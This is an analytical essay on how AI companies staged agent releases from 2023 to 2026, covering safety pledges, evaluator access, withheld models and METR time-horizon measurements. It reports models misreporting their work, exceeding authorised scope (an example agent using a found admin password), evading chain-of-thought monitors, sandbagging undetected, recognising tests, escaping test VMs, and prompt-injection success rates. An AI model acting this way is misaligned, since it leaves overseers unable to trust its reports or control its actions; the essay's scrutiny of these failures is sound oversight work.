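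In 2025 OpenAI described its delayed release of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to expecting AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, The Decoder reports. He argued that the gradual release already reflected OpenAI's later philosophy of iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution, considering what people knew at the time.

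On a charitable reading, OpenAI had learned from experience. The widespread abuse feared from GPT-2 didn't happen, so it was reasonable for the company to revise its view of old precautions. A sceptic would point out that by 2025 OpenAI was selling models to hundreds of millions of people, and that describing its earlier caution as a mistake suited that business. Brundage isn't neutral either, because he had worked on the GPT-2 release.

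The dates support Brundage's view. OpenAI widened access in four steps, with time between them to look for misuse, which is staged release by any ordinary definition. The lack of serious harm does not prove that the caution was excessive. If a release has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, a delay will look unnecessary 19 times out of 20, even when it was the right decision.

In 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers at first and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although the 2025 remark, read as a forecast, implied that it would stop withholding models. OpenAI's view of a text generator from 2019 was a poor predictor of how it would treat agents that could break into other companies' systems.

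### AGI as the condition of a promise

On the day OpenAI released Astra, Greg Brockman said people might look back and decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Days earlier, when a podcast host asked Altman how he was feeling about AGI, he called it "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. Formosa Deportiva carries both Brockman's and Altman's remarks.

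The two men could both be right, because the world can be crossing a threshold even if the threshold is blurred. Brockman also hedged his claim heavily. But he was launching a product for a company that was preparing to sell shares, and announcing a new era is good publicity. Altman's remark was also convenient, because the less the term AGI means, the harder it is to hold OpenAI to anything it promised to do when AGI arrives.

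Suppose a company promises not to let its agents control large bank accounts until it has finished AGI and tested it thoroughly. By Brockman's account, AGI may already be finished, and testing could begin today. If the term is as poorly defined as Altman says, nobody can show whether the company has finished AGI. Under the profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the company would have to wait for its earnings to grow, though earnings don't measure whether an agent can handle a bank account safely. The company could choose whichever definition suited its plans and claim to have kept its promise.

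OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a real promise of this kind. If another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger. If Brockman is right about the AGI era, OpenAI should at least have had to consider whether any rival met that condition before Astra. In practice, OpenAI can always reply that AGI is too poorly defined for anyone to know how close a rival is.

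Vague terms cause fewer problems when a duty applies before AGI arrives. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so the directors' duty to the two attorneys general also depends on what AGI means. But that duty already applies to every safety and security decision, whether or not anyone has announced AGI.

This is a serious problem for any plan to wait for a finished general model. A developer could avoid it by naming a test instead. For instance, it could promise not to let an agent work unsupervised for a week until the agent had completed 95% of a published set of week-long tasks without taking a harmful action. People would argue about the choice of tasks, but they could see whether the agent had passed.

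### Employee-like access for outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". If he meant this literally, the evaluators could have seen how much agency OpenAI gave its models during training and internal use, before any release. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Important limits |
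|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception | It has six weeks and can't publish results about internal-only models |
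| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, one of the assessors, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, so its statement is stronger evidence than a rival's complaint would be.

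In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's own models can read those messages during internal deployment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts the assessors' terms with METR's October recommendation that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

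Mowshowitz's more basic criticism, on his blog thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalls that when he asked colleagues why the company was negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more, nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". Both may resent their former employer, but Korbak knew what such access involves because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack.

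The case for believing OpenAI starts with its record. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting outside experts to test its models. After Hugging Face, outside investigators got six days on site. Apollo now has four months, and Transluce can read models' raw reasoning. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

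The terms also let outsiders see some of the limits. Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the restrictions it works under as an essential part of the agreement. If an employee tells Apollo something that OpenAI won't confirm, Apollo can't publish it without independent evidence, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

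The lack of standards is a weaker defence than it seems. Brundage now leads AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. Its founding framework defined four levels of assurance for AI audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI launched in January 2026, so Altman could have named one of these levels in September instead of choosing a phrase that sounded precise but had no agreed meaning.

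OpenAI has not kept the pledge yet, but Altman gave no deadline, so the company can still say it is working toward it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second, broader assessment in early 2027. It will be a better test of the pledge if evaluators can read Slack, talk to staff whom OpenAI hasn't chosen, and check whether the company follows its own rules. Someone who heard Altman in September would have been right to predict that outsiders would get more access than before, but badly misled if they had planned on outsiders getting the same access as employees.

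### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, introduced the safety levels that the company later cited when it released its computer use feature. Under the policy, if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause the training of more powerful models until the safeguards were adequate.

This promise was specific by industry standards. It had a condition, and Anthropic published its reasoning about each level. But Anthropic also wrote the definitions, ran most of the tests and could amend the policy. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and based the policy on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked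 a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic can reasonably defend changing its policy. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the companies least willing to stop will build the most advanced models, and the careful company will have less money for safety research and less influence over the rules. Changing the policy openly was also better than keeping a promise on paper and finding excuses not to follow it. Regular risk reports may also give outsiders more to examine than a pledge Anthropic had never had to carry out.

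The sceptical account is that the pledge brought Anthropic goodwill from employees and officials for more than two years while requiring very little of it, and that Anthropic dropped the pledge when competition made it hard to keep. Anthropic could have made the argument about rivals just as easily in 2023. A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first, so a policy it wrote itself constrains it only as much as the consequences of rewriting that policy, which for Anthropic were some bad publicity.

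Yet within ten months of changing its policy in February, Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks without a pledge requiring it to. It would have been wrong to predict from the policy change that Anthropic wouldn't slow down at all, though six weeks is a short delay.

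## The record of releases, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have released limited agents to the public since 2023, before any of their leaders suggested that AGI had arrived. ChatGPT plugins, which let the chatbot use outside services, came out about three and a half years before Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI era. Later products let models operate a browser, use a whole computer, work for hours, and eventually look for tasks nobody had assigned them.

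Companies announce and date their launches, so the order of these steps is easy to establish, but the companies' motives are much harder to determine. A company might hold a feature back because testers found a flaw, because it is short of computing power, or because a rival is about to launch something similar. The record also omits any system that a company never disclosed.

### Agent products in order

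| Date | Product | New permission | First users | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI) | Fetch web pages, run code and call other companies' services | People on a waiting list, then Plus subscribers | The browser couldn't submit forms, and code ran without internet access |
| October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Read a screen, move a cursor, click and type | Developers, as a public test version | Developers supplied the computer, and Anthropic advised them to isolate it |
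| December 2024 | Project Mariner (Google) | Type, scroll and click in the user's open browser tab | Selected testers | It asked before sensitive actions |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Operate a browser on OpenAI's servers | US subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan | Users entered passwords and payment details themselves and confirmed orders |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine | Programmers, in a limited preview | By default, it asked for approval before acting |
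| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Combine a browser, a command line and connected apps in one task | Pro subscribers, then Plus and Team | 400 messages a month on Pro and 40 on the cheaper plans |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | Act in the user's own browser, where they have already signed in to their accounts | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | It blocked financial sites and asked before buying or publishing anything |
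| November 2025 | Gemini Agent (Google) | Carry out tasks across Gmail, Google Calendar and the web | US subscribers to the Ultra plan | It asked before purchases and messages |
| February 2026 | Frontier (OpenAI) | Work inside a company's systems under the agent's own identity | A limited set of business customers | Each agent has explicit permissions |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | Stay with one project for hours, across apps and files | ChatGPT users, including business customers | Users choose which apps to connect |
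| September 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | Keep working between conversations and look for useful tasks | Adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans in some countries | One dot per user, with read-only tools for background research |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Find and exploit flaws in systems the customer has permission to test | Selected security customers | Identity requirements and monitoring |

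The limits on plugins restricted the model's ability to act. OpenAI's browsing plugin, for instance, could read a restaurant's web page but couldn't fill in the booking form. OpenAI also withdrew a permission in July 2023, when it switched browsing off for nearly three months because users had found that it sometimes displayed the full text of paywalled pages. OpenAI did this to protect publishers' rights, so the decision is weak evidence of how it would respond to a dangerous agent.

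Anthropic and OpenAI first gave their agents different kinds of permission. Claude Code worked on the programmer's own machine, where a bad command could delete real files. Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, so a mistake couldn't damage the user's laptop, though it could still order the wrong groceries. Operator was the weaker agent, but consumers could use it on almost any website, whereas Claude Code did a narrow kind of work for programmers. The products in the table therefore don't increase steadily in agency from top to bottom.

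Google moved at a similar pace. In May 2025 it opened Project Mariner to US subscribers on its most expensive plan, moved the agent from the user's own browser to virtual machines in the cloud, and let it run up to ten tasks at once. Gemini Agent then added access to the user's email and calendar. Google kept the confirmations throughout, which fits its 2024 promise to be gradual.

Claude for Chrome comes closer than most of these products to a staged release with a decision between steps. Before the pilot, Anthropic tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and emails could make the agent act harmfully. These instructions worked in 23.6% of cases without its new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic considered that rate too high for a general release, so it started with 1,000 users and said it would widen access as it became more confident. It opened the extension to everyone on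 the Max plan in November 2025 and to all paying subscribers in December.

### From Operator to Dots

Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a tester who forgot to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot, an always-on agent, noticed, prepared an invoice and sent it after getting approval. This chore is a convenient way to compare OpenAI's consumer agents since January 2025.

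With Operator, the writer would have had to notice the missing invoice, ask for one, and sign in to the invoicing website. Operator could then have filled in the form and asked before sending it. Operator was newly permitted to act on websites, which OpenAI's own browsing tools had for years only read. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published on launch day, describes safeguards in the model and the product, as well as attacks by outside testers.

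ChatGPT agent followed less than six months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* explains that Operator couldn't analyse data, and that deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing long reports from web sources, couldn't interact with websites. ChatGPT agent combined the two and added a command line and connections to apps such as Gmail. It could have searched the writer's email for the agreed fee, calculated the total and filled in the form. The agent could now do more within a single task, but the writer still had to start that task.

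OpenAI acknowledged that with ChatGPT agent there were "more risks than with previous models", according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, an archived news story. It trained the model to ask before destructive or irreversible actions and limited how many messages users could send. The monthly quotas reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* come to about 13 messages a day on the Pro plan and little more than one on the $20 Plus plan. Quotas reduce the number of things that can go wrong, but Pro users paid ten times as much for ten times as many messages, so cost was probably at least as important a reason for the quotas as caution.

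OpenAI released ChatGPT Work almost a year later. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that breaks a complex project into smaller steps and completes them by itself, working for hours if necessary. The writer could have asked it to go through a year of emails and prepare every missing invoice. The release mainly allowed longer tasks, but it also let the agent choose more of its own sub-goals. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs people to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks, so users who preferred the more limited product can no longer choose it.

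Dots arrived less than twelve weeks after ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own, and the dot keeps making progress between conversations. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and stays separate from the user's computer unless the user explicitly gives it access. The user no longer has to start each task, so the writer can get an invoice without remembering that one is due.

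A user who starts every task knows roughly what the agent is doing and when. If the agent finds its own tasks, the user may first hear of one when the agent asks for approval, and won't hear of it at all if the rules don't require approval. OpenAI responded by restricting the tools for this background research. Engadget reports that the dot can use them to read from connected apps, but not to send messages, change anything in the apps or control a browser. The invoice still needs a separate step with broader permissions.

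Agents in every release have asked for approval before some actions, but users and developers now have more control over when they ask. OpenAI wrote Operator's rules. Dots start with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests that programmers who build agents on the model instruct it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. Gwern's economic argument would lead to roughly the same arrangement, with people reserving the questions for actions they can't undo.

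OpenAI kept expanding Dots after the launch. On 28 October it began letting US Pro users text their dots, and the dots can text them first. OpenAI had the connection to its messaging partner tested for security holes, which was sensible but did not test how dots behave.

It is less clear that OpenAI made a real decision between ChatGPT Work and Dots. It limited the launch of Dots by plan, age and country, and left it off by default for large organisations, which resembles a staged release. But dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which had been public for only 26 days, leaving little time to study how people used it. OpenAI also let eligible users run dots for a month without using up their allowances. That would be an odd choice if OpenAI were mainly worried about what dots might do, although it is also a quick way to gain experience.

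Competition could explain the timing just as well. Meta's personal agent, Muse, had become hugely popular the week before, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI also announced Dots at its annual developer conference, where it would have needed something to announce by a date fixed in advance.

### Agents for organisations

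OpenAI's agents for businesses raise a different problem, because a mistake can affect customers who never chose to use an agent. When OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier in February, it compared agents to new employees, who need training, feedback and access to the right systems. Each agent has its own identity and explicit permissions. An insurer could let an agent read claims but not pay them, and could trace an unexpected change to the agent that made it.

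OpenAI started with a limited set of customers and planned to widen access over the following months. Its engineers work alongside customers and report what they learn to OpenAI's researchers, so the company can use experience with weak agents to change later models. It also claimed that the way businesses build and run agents was holding them back, rather than model intelligence. If that is right, there was a considerable agency overhang in early 2026. But OpenAI was selling a product to fix this problem, and gave no measurement of how much ability was going unused.

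OpenAI has tightened access to its computer security agents as the models have become stronger. In December 2025 it was testing Aardvark, an agent that looks for software flaws and proposes repairs, with a private group of users and preparing a "trusted access" programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. By November 2026 it had GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws, work out how attackers could exploit them, and help fix them. OpenAI first released it to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the part of its security programme for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, and plans to extend it to the rest of Daybreak Red, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

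OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber on its own systems before selling it. In controlled tests, agents using it and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. Internal use made the later release safer in this case, because a customer running the same agents on an unpatched system might have discovered the flaws through an uncontrolled escape.

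New customers have to meet stricter requirements for identity and account security, and the system checks in with OpenAI more often when a request is risky. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) also reports that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak's less permissive tier, which is for defenders, put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Gated access slows down defenders as well as attackers, and how worthwhile that is depends on how far the open models lag behind, which OpenAI can't control.

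### Models held back or restricted in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first prominent model of 2026 that a company announced but didn't offer to the public. Anthropic gave it only to approved organisations (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Anthropic was mainly concerned that people would misuse the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and wanted the approved organisations to repair important software before others had the same ability. A better-behaved model with the same skill would have raised the same concern.

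OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely but limited its most dangerous abilities. Some security customers got access on 3 September and other paying customers were to follow, but the free tier and the cheapest paid plan were excluded, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave the stronger cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It may have excluded the cheapest plans because large models are expensive to run, rather than for safety.

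The decision on Astra depended on whether its safeguards were good enough for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI judged that they were. As evidence, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resisted attempts to get around its rules better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. OpenAI also began monitoring all external use of Astra with tools for signs that the model was acting against the user's intentions.

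But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. A model's chain of thought is the text in which it reasons before answering, and monitors check it for signs of misbehavior. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI evidently judged that this decline in monitorability stayed within the limit Jakub Pachocki had mentioned but not specified.

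Astra may have drawn half as many flags because it misbehaved half as much, or partly because it hides misbehaviour better. OpenAI says that Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers instructed it to, and that the company's other tests also found it less likely to break safety rules. That makes a real drop in misbehaviour the more likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out better hiding. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

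OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex work with less human help, so these faults were in the abilities it was trying to improve.

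Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Suppose an agent is updating a customer database and the system refuses it access to one table. A lazy agent gives up on the whole job, although it could have finished most of it. An agent that ignores its limits finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to continue. A good agent updates what it can and asks about the rest. Training that rewards finished tasks favours the agent that steals the password over the one that asks, because it finishes more tasks, unless the training also penalises the theft.

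This is fairly good evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product the day before its developer conference, while its main rival was selling a competing model. But customers would have complained about an agent that misreports its work even if it had posed no danger. OpenAI had both safety and business reasons to delay, so the case doesn't show what it would do when the two conflict.

OpenAI also withheld less than the headlines suggested. On 29 September, the day after the announcement, it launched Dots and released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model in the same series. It released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI held back its strongest new model because the model exceeded its authority, but gave the previous one, GPT-6 Astra, more freedom to act than any earlier consumer product had. This makes sense if GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its limits. It also shows why a list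 of models is a poor guide to how quickly the public is getting more capable agents.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1. Customers therefore got an improved Astra between two and seven weeks later than planned. Bloomberg (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, when OpenAI had reason to want attention.

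It is hard to tell what had improved enough to allow the release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, an agent might report that a new website is ready without mentioning that the payment page failed its last test. A similar fault helped stop the release of GPT-6.1, which had trouble communicating what it had done. OpenAI's results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 could still be much more honest than GPT-6.1.

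In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since a model that recognises tests can behave better in them than elsewhere. He credits OpenAI with reporting these problems plainly. After finding that both GPT-6.2 models were easier to trick, the company made them refuse more high-risk requests.

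OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. These included stricter cyber limits that may hinder some legitimate security work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). The decision to release the model seems to have depended at least partly on these safeguards, since the published tests don't show a clear improvement in its behaviour over GPT-6. Relying on safeguards is a legitimate way to reduce risk, but it is less reassuring for agents, because people give them passwords, files and accounts that the developer doesn't control.

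9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access. The restriction could reflect safety tests, a shortage of computing power or an ordinary trial with favoured customers, so it is weak evidence of how cautious Google is.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited misuse, safeguards or behaviour as their reasons for holding models back. Neither said it was waiting for a model to become more general. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant case for the choice between releasing in stages and waiting, because its problems concerned how it acted as an agent, and OpenAI kept selling a weaker agent while it worked on them.

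### Use inside the company before release

A model's first users are usually its developer's own staff. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model. For about seven months, the company had a considerably better model than the public did, and the public didn't know how much better it was. GPT-4 wasn't much of an agent, so the gap mainly left the public uninformed. The same gap matters more for a model that can write software, run experiments and help build its successor.

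Apollo Research's 2025 report on internal deployment describes how a company could use its best models to speed up its own AI research, with fewer safeguards than it would apply to a product, and so pull far ahead without outsiders noticing. People could lose control of the automated research, or a few people at the company could gain enormous power from systems that nobody else has. Apollo recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, decide which staff may use a model and for what, and share some information with governments.

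OpenAI has since come to treat internal use as dangerous in itself. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. For Astra and similar models, it isolated the systems more strictly and encrypted the copies it saves during training. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use it.

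The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff in 2026 shows why testing a model before internal use isn't enough. Staff had used it on open-ended problems, and OpenAI says some of that work disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the persistence that made the model good at such problems also gave it more chances to do things users didn't want.

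Simple arithmetic helps explain how OpenAI's tests could miss this. Suppose a model does something unacceptable once in every 1,000 steps on average. A test of 20 steps has a 2% chance of catching it, because 1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02. Over a job of 5,000 steps, the model has a more than 99% chance of doing it at least once. A model can therefore pass nearly all of its short tests and still misbehave on almost every long job. Real failures needn't be spread evenly. Some may appear only after the model has met repeated obstacles, so a short test would never reveal them.

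OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that tests should match the kind and length of work a model does in real use. Its new monitoring checks a whole run instead of one action at a time, which matters when each step is harmless by itself. For example, copying, renaming and uploading a file may each be routine, but together they could leak confidential data. OpenAI also gave users more ways to see what the model was doing and to intervene.

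OpenAI reports that doing better on tests built from the observed failures led to safer behaviour when the model returned to use. If so, lessons from one period of internal use carried over to the next, at least for the same model. However, OpenAI judged its own success, and the public learned about the episode only because the company described it in July. The record would not include an equally serious failure that another company chose not to disclose.

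Outsiders can see somewhat more of this stage than they could in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment, and Mowshowitz describes the controls on staff use of GPT-6.2 as similar to those on customers' use. The scale of use can still differ. When Dots launched, a ChatGPT subscriber could have one dot, while OpenAI's researchers have run groups of 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

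## Measurements and forecasts of agent capability

A company can let an agent work on a project for a week even if the agent usually goes wrong within the first hour, so a record of launches should also show how long a job agents could finish at the time. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2019. In ordinary work, though, the jobs agents can finish are much shorter than METR's figures suggest.

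### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first hires specialists in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. METR then puts a model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff review any run in which the model seems to have exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.

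*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* finds this point by fitting a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is:

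chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When the task length t equals the 50% horizon h, the chance of success is one half. The number b comes from the data and sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two values imply a b of about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 a 39% chance of completing a four-hour task.

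METR times people who have never seen the task before, so a two-hour task would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, while someone who already knew the software might need far less. METR also excludes jobs that split easily into separate pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because an agent doesn't have to remember the first problem to solve the last.

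### From four minutes to a working week

Most of the values below come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's inventors.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
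| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval: 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026, approved organisations only | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week, on a newer set of tasks |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours, although the model did not change. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error (METR 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

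The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is a more serious problem. Its upper bound of 66 hours is 13 times its lower bound of five hours, a difference of nearly four doublings. If horizons double every four months, METR's uncertainty about this one model covers about 15 months of progress. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 was already solving some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

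METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so the working week is only approximate.

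The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human task times, including the attempts in which people had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

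Ability may not grow by equal amounts with each doubling of the time horizon, even if the doubling time is reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises with length again. The tenfold increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 happened mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably took less improvement in ability than the tenfold increase from half an hour to five hours.

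### How steady improvement can look sudden

By the p^n formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes them 90% of the time. Now suppose developers halve the error rate every four months:

| Month | Errors per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% |
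| 8 | 2% | 13% |
| 12 | 1% | 37% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 78% |

A business that tried the agent in month 4 would find it useless. If the business tried again a year later, it would see the agent finish most of the jobs and might reasonably think someone had made a breakthrough. METR's researchers attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also observes that agents often have the skills for single steps but struggle to string them together.

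This explanation can be tested with the 80% horizon. If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake at every step, the task length at which it succeeds half the time should be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For GPT-5 the ratio was 5.5. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% and 27 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 10.7. Both ratios are well above 3.1, so the assumption of a constant risk per step is clearly wrong for these agents.

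According to METR's results page, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random, only 3–7% of these tasks would have had all successes or all failures across six runs. Some tasks must therefore have been far harder for GPT-5 than others of similar length.

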